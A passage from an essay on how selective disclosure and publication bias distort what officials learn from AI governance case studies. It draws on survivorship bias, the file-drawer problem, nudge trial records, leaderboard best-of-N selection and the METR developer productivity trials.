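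Verrecchia's model has a fixed cost of publishing, and Smith notes a common criticism, that the cost should depend on what the firm discloses. For AI deployers it clearly does. A ministry that reports a successful review board loses little more than the time it takes to fill in the form. But if it reports that its hiring tool rejected qualified women for a year, and that the officers who signed off the decisions did not notice, it gives the rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

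Lawyers can have good reason to stop a failure report that the project team would have been willing to write, partly because an admission can attract regulators, as the European Commission's inquiries after AI companies' own disclosures have shown. Voluntary reporting schemes in aviation and medicine reduce this fear by giving those who report some legal protection. The OECD's call for cases offers publicity, which mainly benefits those that succeeded.

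Liability can suppress good news as well. Jin and colleagues describe a model in which a drug company stays silent about possible health risks for fear of litigation, and its silence also crowds out favourable disclosures. If an AI deployer's lawyers refuse to publish anything because of this risk, the collection has fewer cases but does not necessarily become more favourable. The bias comes from organisations that let each team decide what to publish, or that approve only flattering accounts.

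Procurement gives suppliers a more direct reason to be selective, since the reader of a FactSheet is a government agency that might buy the product. An error rate of 8% may be excellent for a difficult task, but a vendor that reports it may lose the contract to a competitor that leaves its own rate blank. Unravelling would require the agency to assume that the competitor's rate is worse, and the laboratory results suggest that it often won't.

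When an AI system fails, neither the agency that bought it nor the supplier has much reason to publish the failure, even if both discuss it frankly in private. An official who chose an expensive product and wrote the rules for its use would have to admit to a poor purchase, perhaps while asking for next year's budget. The supplier may hope to use the agency as a reference for other customers, and the agency may need the supplier's help to fix whatever went wrong.

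Reputation can also discourage organisations from starting to report. Jin and colleagues mention a model in which a firm withholds even good results, because publishing them now would make silence harder to explain when results are bad. A company that publishes its chatbot's error rate every spring will face questions the first year it doesn't. This might explain why some companies submitted a first report under the Hiroshima framework but no second one, although a change of staff or priorities would look the same from outside.

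Protecting trade secrets is the motive whose effect is hardest to predict. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Successes often meet this definition. Smith's notes distinguish good news that would discourage competitors, which a firm wants to publish, from good news that would encourage them, which it may prefer to hide. A bank that has found a cheap way to catch errors in its lending model might keep the method secret so that other banks keep paying for an expensive one. Information about failures can be valuable too, since a rival that learns a review procedure wasted a year can skip it. Secrecy therefore keeps both successes and failures from being reported. It should matter less to ministries, which rarely compete for customers.

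Which results an organisation withholds depends partly on whom it is trying to please, and not every audience rewards a good record. Kim and Lyon found in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* that some utilities understated their environmental achievements. Utilities with low profits were more likely to do this in deregulated states, where market pressure was stronger and investors might regard green spending as wasteful. Growing firms and those that needed regulators to approve new projects were more likely to exaggerate. By analogy, an AI company might describe its thorough safety reviews to a government but say little about them to investors who think reviews delay products.

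### When candour pays

Organisations do sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often company managers issue unfavourable forecasts. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits over news that comes out late. A manager who admits to bad news may also earn a reputation for being forthcoming, so that investors believe the good news. An AI vendor could benefit in the same way. If it publishes its failures with handwritten forms, an agency that reads about them has more reason to trust its figures for typed ones.

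Organisations benefit from candour only if their audience can tell it from concealment. In the experiment with feedback, receivers learned to distrust silence, and senders responded by revealing more of their mediocre numbers. The 2022 study of climate disclosures found a comparable difference between industries. In sectors with high emissions, companies that were already efficient used disclosure to demonstrate their lead to regulators and others. In consumer sectors, companies disclosed at high rates regardless of their footprint, which the study calls "cheap talk". The climate evidence concerns good performers who wanted recognition, so it supports only part of the case for admitting failure, but it does suggest that disclosures are more informative when someone knowledgeable is watching.

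Repeated reporting also helps because old figures become awkward to defend. E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes an analysis of voluntary reports that 724 large American companies published between 2010 and 2024. The companies later revised 58% of their emissions estimates, usually upwards. These corrections show that companies will publish less flattering figures when they report on the same quantity again. The OECD's yearly updates could produce similar corrections for AI if organisations were asked to report the same measure on the form each time.

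Grossman showed that a seller who cannot prove quality in advance can instead offer a warranty against something the buyer will observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI vendor could promise a refund if its system exceeds a stated error rate on the agency's own files. The agency would not have to trust the vendor's account of past projects, and the promise would be expensive for a vendor with a poor system.

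These rewards are mostly available to organisations that deal with the same people again. A vendor that wants to renew a contract has a reason to warn the buyer about a fault the buyer will discover anyway. The ministry with the failed sign-off rule would be writing for officials abroad whom it may never meet. Those officials would save money and time by not repeating its mistake, but the ministry would have to answer for it at home.

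## What can be learned from successful cases alone

When organisations publish what went well and withhold the rest, officials have mostly successes to learn from. The usual illustration of this problem comes from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a Columbia University research group that advised the American military, studied the damage on aircraft that had returned from combat. In the popular story, officers want to add armour where the returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to put it where there are few, because planes hit there did not come back.

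In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story. W. Allen Wallis, Wald's colleague in the group, did recall that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. But Wald's memoranda from about 1943, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), consist almost entirely of calculations.

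In one example, 400 planes go into combat. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 60 return with between one and five hits, and 20 do not return. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 20, and that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. Thirty-two planes came back with exactly one hit. If the bullets had been harmless, 32/q planes would have come back with one hit, and by the same reasoning the 20 that came back with two hits stand for 20/q². Since 80 planes must have taken at least one hit, the full set has to add up to 80:

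32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. About 12 of the 20 missing planes would have fallen to their first hit.

Wald looked for the weak parts of a plane by comparing the hits on returning planes with the hits expected. In one of his hypothetical examples, the engines make up about 25% of the area exposed to cannon fire but take only 14% of the cannon hits on returning planes. Wald calculated from this shortfall that a cannon hit to the engines would have a 53% chance of destroying the plane, and noted that such results could help decide where to place armour.

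Wald knew how many planes had been lost, even though he never saw them. He also had a reasonable idea of where bullets would hit planes in general, whether or not they returned. Readers of AI case studies usually don't know how many cases went unreported or what a typical case looks like.

### Why risky practices look good

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers who observe other organisations see a biased sample, because many poor performers have disappeared and because books and the business press concentrate on winners. To these managers, who lack the information Wald had, risky practices appear to improve performance even if they have no relation to it among all the organisations that tried them.

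A risky practice produces more very good results and more very bad results than a cautious one. Observers who see only the good results credit the practice for them. Denrell expected this to favour practices that are unreliable or poorly informed, or that concentrate resources in one place.

Suppose some ministries spread their AI oversight budget over several modest checks, while an equal number spend all of it on a single monitoring tool. Each ministry measures its result on a scale where 0 means no change and higher is better. The results of each approach follow a bell curve with an average of 0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary, is 1 for the modest checks and 3 for the single tool. Ministries publish only results above 1.

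| | Several modest checks | One monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of all attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Attempts with a result above 1 | 16% | 37% |
| Share of published stories | 30% | 70% |
| Average published result | 1.5 | 3.1 |

An official who reads the stories will see the tool mentioned more than twice as often as the modest checks, with results twice as good. The stories don't show that 37% of ministries using the tool had results below −1, compared with 16% of those using the modest checks.

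Stricter selection makes this worse. If collectors feature only results above 2, 92% of the stories come from the tool, and the share rises to 99% if they require results above 3. The tool can look better even if it does harm on average. With an average result of −1 and the same standard deviation of 3, it would account for 61% of the stories with results above 1, and the tool's stories would average 2.8. Collectors who look for the most impressive cases may therefore be selecting the practices with the most variable results.

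The published results from the tool would vary far more than those from the modest checks, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 compared with 0.4. A reader who had dozens of comparable figures could notice this and suspect that the missing results vary widely too. AI case studies rarely offer comparable figures, and nobody has established which AI governance practices are risky in this sense, so the example shows only how large the effect could be.

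Some personal qualities look good for the same reason. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a seminar at which Denrell heard that people who start several companies are unusually persistent and can win support for projects that most others doubt. Denrell thought these qualities were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad project wastes far more money if its leader is stubborn and persuasive. The official who pushed an AI system through despite the legal department's doubts might appear in a case study as a determined leader, but an official who did the same with a worse system would probably not appear in one.

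Adding some failures to the collection would help less if people wrote them up after learning the outcome. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to describe a decision as visionary when it turns out well and as reckless when it turns out badly. A reader might therefore mistake the same practice for two different ones.

### What successful projects have in common

Guidance often lists the features that successful projects share. Denrell's example for students was that all successful executives brush their teeth. Brushing their teeth is obviously not why they succeeded, but a shared feature that sounds relevant, such as a minister's backing, is easier to mistake for a cause.

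Suppose that 100 AI projects succeeded and 100 failed, and that 80 of the successful ones had a minister's backing. Each row of the table is consistent with these figures.

| Failed projects with backing | All projects with backing | Success rate with backing | Success rate without backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60% | 67% | 25% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 88% | 46% | 80% |

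In the top row, projects with a minister's backing succeed much more often. In the middle row, backing makes no difference. In the bottom row, projects do better without it, perhaps because ministers prefer ambitious projects that are hard to carry out. Someone who has read only about the 100 successes cannot tell which row is true.

Several scholars noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew quickly while their governments kept tight control over workers, and concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where governments banned or completely controlled unions, or where violence against workers was severe. The scores showed no relationship with growth from 1960 to 1982,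 because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

Geddes acknowledged that such a simple test could not disprove the theory, because other differences between countries might hide a real effect. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubted the result. They thought that one of Geddes's comparisons, which covered only the more advanced developing countries, left out relevant exporters in East Asia. They also thought that labor unrest had caused the economic crises in Chile and Argentina, so slow growth there was not evidence against the theory. With these changes, they expected the comparison to show a link between repression and growth. Both sides needed evidence from countries beyond the five successes to make their arguments.

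The table also suggests a way to learn from successes without finding every failure. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, success is more likely with the feature than without it. In the top row, 80% of successful projects had a minister's backing, compared with 60% of all projects. In the middle row the two figures are equal, and in the bottom row backing is less common among the successes. A government could therefore make this comparison without knowing which projects had failed, if it had a complete register of AI projects that recorded who backed each one. The comparison would show only a correlation, since ministers may choose to back projects that would have done well anyway.

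The sample of successes has to be representative, and a handful of featured cases is not. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with 17 successes, of which only six have a certain feature. An author who picks five of the 17 can easily pick four that have it. The feature then seems typical of success, although most of the 17 lack it and it is more common among the failures in the example.

Their experiment tested whether such examples change what people believe. Participants bet on whether a startup founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout was more likely to reach a value of a billion dollars. Some first saw five successful companies, each with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same companies, each with a different founder who had dropped out. A control group saw no examples. The researchers told all participants that a correct bet could earn them a dollar, twice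 their basic fee, and that the startups in the bet would come from a representative database.

The main analysis covered 1,317 people who had all correctly answered questions about how the examples were chosen. Of those who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. Most were at least fairly confident. Many also gave reasons that did not appear in the examples, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

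Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge that forcing people to choose one side may have made the effect look larger. An official choosing an AI policy also has more time and advice than someone placing a one-dollar bet. But the evidence swayed participants even though they knew exactly what was wrong with it, which is another reason to doubt that a warning at the front of a collection would be enough.

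### Successes that leave no story

Successes can also be missing from published cases, especially when a practice works by preventing something. Suppose the hypothetical ministry's review board examines the hiring tool before launch, finds that it marks down applicants who have taken career breaks, and stops the project. The ministry never uses the tool, so it has no complaints to count or shortlists to compare. The OECD's form for use cases accepts projects that were "not initiated", but the ministry would have to consider the stopped project an achievement worth submitting.

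The missing cases could be the most valuable. Suppose review boards in many ministries consider 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would cause serious harm. The boards stop 30 of the harmful proposals and approve the other 20 by mistake. The public hears about those 20, and ministries voluntarily report some of the 950 harmless projects as successes, though most would have gone just as well without a board. A reader who counted only the visible cases would conclude that the boards had never stopped a harmful system, when they had stopped 60% of them.

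Researchers who study military deterrence have a similar difficulty, because a threat that works may produce no crisis to study. Collier and Mahoney recount that Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of deterrence dealt almost exclusively with failures. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who had written a major study of this kind, answered that they needed only failures to explain why deterrence fails in different ways. Collier and Mahoney accepted this defence, but objected where George and Smoke also used their cases to judge the general theory of deterrence. Similarly, a collection of systems that boards wrongly approved could show what boards tend to overlook, but not how often they succeed.

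Not every stopped project is a success. The boards in the example might also have stopped 100 harmless systems, and those decisions would look just as prudent in the minutes. A stopped system produces no results, so evidence that the board was right to stop it has to come from elsewhere. For example, the ministry might have tested the tool on old applications before the board met, or another employer might have bought the same tool and discovered the problem after launch.

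Unreported successes can also distort comparisons between practices. Human sign-off operates on a running system, which produces figures a ministry can publish. Some of a review board's best decisions stop a system before it runs, so there are no such figures to publish. A collection of volunteered cases could therefore make sign-off look more useful than a board, even if the board prevented more harm. To find out whether published cases make boards look better or worse than they are, a researcher would need a list of every proposal the boards considered, including the ones they rejected.

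### The dispute over choosing cases by outcome

Scholars who compare a few countries or wars in depth often choose cases because they share an outcome, such as a revolution. In *Designing Social Inquiry*, a 1994 textbook on research methods, Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba told researchers to avoid this. They wrote that if every case has the same outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" without considering cases that turned out differently.

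Collier and Mahoney accepted much of the criticism but thought the ban went too far. They noted that a later passage in the textbook is milder, allowing that such a study may be a useful first step and can suggest hypotheses. They also thought the textbook treated two problems as one. The first is the lack of any contrast, when a researcher treats all the cases simply as successes and looks for what they share. The second arises when the cases differ in how well they did but all lie above some threshold, which is what statisticians usually mean when they warn about selecting cases by outcome.

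Collier and Mahoney illustrate the problem of studying only successes with invented data on regional governments, loosely based on Robert Putnam's theory that governments perform better where citizens are more active in public life. Across all the regions, each extra point of civic activity goes with 0.77 more points of government performance. Among the regions that scored at least 120 for performance, the figure falls to 0.18. Regions with little civic activity could reach 120 only if something else, such as a strong economy, had raised their performance, and including them among the high performers makes civic activity look less important than it is.

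The same thing could happen with careful human review. Suppose officers who spend longer on each file catch more unfair recommendations, but a collection includes only ministries with very fair hiring. A ministry whose officers spend little time on each file will qualify only if it has some other advantage, such as an unusually good AI system. Readers will see ministries with quick and careful reviews doing about equally well, and may conclude that time per file doesn't matter.

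Selecting successes can exaggerate how well a practice usually turns out and hide how much the results depend on doing it properly. This affects even readers who care only about the best performers. In Collier and Mahoney's data, two of the successful regions differ greatly in performance. Civic activity seems to explain little of that gap when only successful regions are analyzed, but nearly all of it when the full set is.

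Studying successful cases closely may add another error. Researchers are good at finding the unusual circumstances that made a case exceptional, and may then overestimate how much those circumstances matter elsewhere. Collier and Mahoney suspected this in Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, which studied ten trading nations that were already competitive or quickly becoming so. Porter included failed industries, but only within those ten countries, and concluded that each nation's problems and remedies were unique. A wider set of countries might have revealed more shared causes. An AI case study that credits one gifted official with a project's success could be wrong in the same way.

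Collier and Mahoney warn, however, that a broad comparison can mix cases where different causes are at work. If sign-off helps in hiring, where an officer can read an application in ten minutes, but not in fraud detection, where checking one alert takes days, an average over both would mislead officials in either field. To avoid this, Collier and Mahoney would accept a narrower comparison and some risk of selection bias. An official could reasonably study only hiring systems, but should still include ones that failed.

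Collier and Mahoney also defend the close study of one or two successes when little is known about a subject. A researcher who rushes into a large comparison may measure the wrong things. If nobody has watched how officers carry out sign-off, researchers surveying 200 ministries might ask whether each has a sign-off rule, when the important question is whether officers ever disagree with the AI. Collier and Mahoney still advise researchers to include a contrasting case where they can, even if it is secondary to the main one.

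### Uses that survive the objection

Successes can refute a claim that something is necessary for success. A single well-documented project that succeeded without a minister's backing would show that such backing isn't necessary. How the project entered the collection, and how many failures were missing from it, wouldn't matter. Collier and Mahoney connect this kind of elimination with John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what cases with the same outcome have in common.

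A counterexample can refute a claim only if it belongs to the group the claim is about. Geddes tested Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions on nine Latin American countries, and found revolutions where Skocpol's causes were absent. Collier and Mahoney reply that Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded three of the revolutions Geddes used. Similarly, a startup that succeeded without a minister's backing would not refute a claim that ministries need such backing to succeed.

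It takes many successful cases to show that a condition is probably necessary. If one in five successes lacked a minister's backing, the chance that 14 successes picked at random all had it would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Fourteen such cases would be good evidence that success without backing is fairly rare. But volunteered cases are not a random sample, and successes without a minister's backing may be underreported because those teams struggle to get permission to publish. Even a necessary condition, such as having electricity, may be useless as advice because failed projects met it too.

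Successful cases are also useful for process tracing, which examines how a result came about in a single case. Suppose the ministry's logs record that officers overturned 40 of the tool's rejections, and that 25 of those applicants were later hired and did well. That would be good evidence that sign-off helped those 25 people, even if the ministry published the story because it was flattering.

Such evidence does not make the case typical. Collier and Mahoney argue that studying many features of one case cannot correct selection bias, because learning more about an exceptional case leaves it just as exceptional. They still consider the method valuable, as did Campbell, a psychologist they cite, who had argued that it eases the shortage of observations in case studies. The official who reads about the 25 applicants learns one way in which sign-off can work, and can check whether the same conditions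 hold in their own organization, such as officers having the time and authority to overrule the tool.

A success shows that something is feasible, and it is more informative when the conditions were unfavourable. Researchers sometimes choose a "least likely" case, where they would expect a theory to fail, or a "most likely" one, where they would expect it to hold. If a town with two IT staff manages to review every AI system before launch, a large ministry would struggle to argue that this is impossible. The town would learn much less from the ministry's success. Hertog describes the older grounds for choosing such cases as "relatively hazy", since they rest on a researcher's judgement of what was likely, but a reader can at least compare staff and budgets. Collections of volunteered cases tend to include few of the more informative kind. Most of the early Hiroshima reports, for example,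 came from large enterprises. A small organisation that wants to know what it can manage would learn more from one account by an organisation its own size than from all the reports from large ones.

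## How null results drop out before publication

A ministry may never publish a null result even when it has no reason to hide it. Suppose it compares shortlists from offices with and without human sign-off, finds no difference and tells its minister. To share the finding publicly, someone would have to spend days turning an internal note into a case study that few people want to read. Researchers in other fields have had the same problem for decades, and a few have counted the results that went unpublished.

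### Results that nobody writes up

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the tendency for null results to go unpublished the "file drawer problem", after the place where unpublished studies end up. In the worst case, every published finding is a fluke. If 100 teams test a measure that does nothing, about five will get a statistically significant result by chance. If only those five publish, every study that readers find will report an effect.

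Unpublished studies are hard to count, but Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits managed it in 2014 because they had a known set of studies to follow. The studies came from TESS, an American programme funded by the National Science Foundation, which runs survey experiments that researchers propose and has a record of each one, whether or not it was published. Lee (2026) reports in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Chauhan (2026) adds in *Dead Science Walking* that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published.

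Together, these figures imply that researchers wrote up roughly a third of the null results and more than nine in ten of the strong ones. The gap existed before any editor saw a paper, and it was no wider at publication. Editors may still be partly responsible, since researchers who expect a rejection have little reason to write. But if AI case studies follow the same pattern, a collector such as the OECD could stop asking for "measurable impact" and still receive few null results, because most teams that got them would not have written them up.

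### Two government units that kept every trial

The closest parallel to policy guidance comes from "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. A typical nudge is a simpler letter or a reminder to renew a savings plan. In the United States, the Office of Evaluation Sciences tests nudges with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team tested them mainly with cities. Both units recorded every trial from 2015 onwards, whatever the result, and gave DellaVigna and Linos access to their records for *RCTs to Scale* (2022).

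By July 2019 the units had run 165 trials, 87% of which had never appeared in an academic paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 that could be compared. These were randomised, had a clear control group, used no financial incentives and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person got vaccinated. The 126 trials covered 241 nudges and 23.5 million people. For comparison, they applied the same rules to the studies in two reviews of published research, which left 26 trials of 74 nudges with about 505,000 people.

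Nudges reported in the journals raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 26%. In the units' records, the average increase was 1.4 points, from a baseline of 17%. The median increase was 4.1 points in the journals and 0.5 points in the units' records.

People who knew the published research overestimated the effects of the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academics and 28 nudge practitioners to predict the average effect in those trials. The median prediction was 4 percentage points among academics and 1.95 among practitioners. The practitioners did not predict better across the board, since they greatly underestimated the effects in trials published in journals. They seem to have known their own kind of trial well, including those with unremarkable results that nobody publishes.

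To find out how much of the gap came from selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos took the strongest result in each paper and divided the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically throws an estimate off. By convention, a result counts as significant if this ratio exceeds 1.96. Nine papers had a ratio between 1.96 and 2.96, but only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96. The units' records showed no such jump at the threshold. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. A statistical correction for the missing trials lowered the journals' average from 8.7 points to 3.9, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. A second version of the correction, which also accounted for the type of nudge, closed 77% of it. They summarise the share as about 70%.

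Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves. In the journals, 28% of the nudges involved meeting people in person, compared with fewer than 1% of the units' nudges, which mostly arrived by e-mail or post. The journals also had many more nudges about the environment, and both types had unusually large effects. Having academics on the team made no visible difference, since federal trials with university researchers had about the same average effect as federal trials in general.

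Trial size mattered too, but only in combination with selective publication. The median nudged group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. A small trial can reliably detect only a large effect, so if only significant results get published, small trials appear in print mainly when their estimates are large, which may be partly due to luck. DellaVigna and Linos simulated the average published effect, in percentage points, under each combination of conditions.

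| Nudges | Trial size | All results published | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government units' | Large, as in the units | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Government units' | Small, as in the journals | 1.39 | 3.35 |
| Journals' | Large, as in the units | 3.78 | 6.26 |
| Journals' | Small, as in the journals | 3.81 | 7.33 |

When every result is published, small trials give the same average as large ones. Selective publication would make the units' nudges look more effective than they were, by a factor of 1.7 in large trials and 2.4 in small ones. An AI pilot in a single personnel office is likely to resemble the small trials.

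The units' own academic papers show that selection can also introduce little bias. Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 trials for an academic audience. In the working-paper version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found signs that significant results were overrepresented among these 16, but their average effect was 0.97 points, slightly below the average for all 126. The trials were so large, and their true effects so similar, that picking the significant ones hardly changed the average.

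The difference between 8.7 and 1.4 is much more certain than the explanation for it. The estimate that selective publication accounts for two-thirds of the gap has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and according to the 2020 version, selective publication could explain all of it. The units were not repeating the published trials, so some of the larger effects in the journals may be real. There is also no reason to expect the same sixfold difference in AI governance. The published nudge trials at least had control groups, while the OECD's form for AI cases has no question about them.

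### The best of several attempts

Selection can also happen inside a single evaluation. The published nudge trials tested an average of 2.8 versions of a nudge, compared with 1.9 in the units' trials, and publication seemed to depend on the best-performing version. Only three of the published trials had no significant main result, and the papers on two of them emphasised a significant result for a subgroup or a different outcome.

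To see how large this distortion can be, suppose ten offices try sign-off and it has the same true effect in all of them. Each office's measured result is the true effect plus a chance error, so the office with the best result is the luckiest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten results will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true effect. The figure is 0.56 for the best of two, 1.16 for the best of five, 1.87 for the best of twenty and 2.25 for the best of fifty, so the first few extra attempts add the most.

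If the standard error is 4 percentage points and sign-off has no effect, the best of the ten offices will, on average, report an improvement of about 6 points. There is also a 22% chance that at least one office will report a statistically significant improvement. The ministry could then write a truthful case study about that office.

Choosing the best of ten measures is a little less misleading when they all come from one office than when they are independent, because measures of the same thing tend to rise and fall together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten is on average 1.09 standard errors above the true value, compared with 1.54 for independent measures.

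An evaluator can also choose a flattering comparison. Lee cites Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim's review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of the articles, the researchers claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. A ministry could do the same by comparing its new hiring procedure with the worst year of the old one.

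AI developers could report the best of several attempts on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a request and votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions in early 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in those months.

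To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer who could choose would have published the higher score each time.

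LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best score exploits differences within the margin of error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten about 17 points too high.

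How much developers gained in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but report it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that any such figure depends on how much the versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

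LMArena was right that new votes help, because luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If a model receives as many votes after its selection as before, half of the lucky error remains in the combined score. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also argued that some of the gain is real, since testing helps developers find the better version.

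The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. But Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the operators' first reply had not addressed the main problem, that companies could leave their other scores unpublished. A provisional label does not solve that problem. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, so that readers could tell a developer's only attempt from the best of 27.

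A ministry that has already picked its best office can use LMArena's remedy by measuring that office for another six months and reporting only the new figures.

### Who agrees to be studied

Publishing every result would not remove all the bias, because the places that agree to an evaluation may differ from the rest. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied this using an American programme in which the company Opower mailed households energy-saving tips and comparisons of their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott had the results of all 111 randomised trials of the programme, which covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

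Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. News reports based on the early sites had put the savings at around 2%, so the error was a fifth to a third of that figure. For a national programme, the error would amount to electricity worth $560 million to $920 million.

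Utilities had sensibly started with their heaviest energy users, who responded more to the reports. Wealthier and more environmentally minded places adopted the programme earlier, and their residents also responded more. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the programme worked, and then saw smaller savings. These differences arose without anyone hiding failures. AI governance could easily follow the same pattern, and the agencies that volunteered for Australia's impact assessment pilot may be an example.

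In medicine, this kind of selection may have led to deaths. Allcott describes research by Wennberg and colleagues on an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons whose patients had rarely died. The operation worked in these trials, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates at hospitals outside the trials were significantly higher, and some of their patients might have been better off with drugs.

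Early sites can also make a programme look worse than it is. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already have other good programmes, so a new one has less to improve. A ministry with excellent personnel officers might gain little from a sign-off rule that would help a careless ministry a great deal.

Two trials of AI coding tools by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, show selection hiding a benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when it was. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.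 A case study by their employers based on these impressions would have reported a success.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR called the results unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. It had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

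Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. If the programmer submits only the 70 to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%, although AI would save 27.5% across all 100.

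METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), started from an overall speedup of about 6% and reached about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and programmers. Its author chose assumptions to produce a high figure, so 20% is closer to an upper estimate than a best guess.

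The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore overstate how much AI slowed these programmers across all their work, even in early 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since.

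METR asked people why they chose not to take part and what they had withheld, so readers can tell which way its estimates probably err. Readers of AI governance case collections usually have to guess the direction of the error.

### The case for publishing negative AI results

Several recent papers argue that AI research needs more published failures. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, worry that policymakers cannot see the limits of AI if researchers publish only what worked. Failures go unpublished, they say, because journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time, other researchers rarely cite them, and funders prefer good news. They recommend more money for conference workshops that invite such work, and registering plans before an experiment begins.

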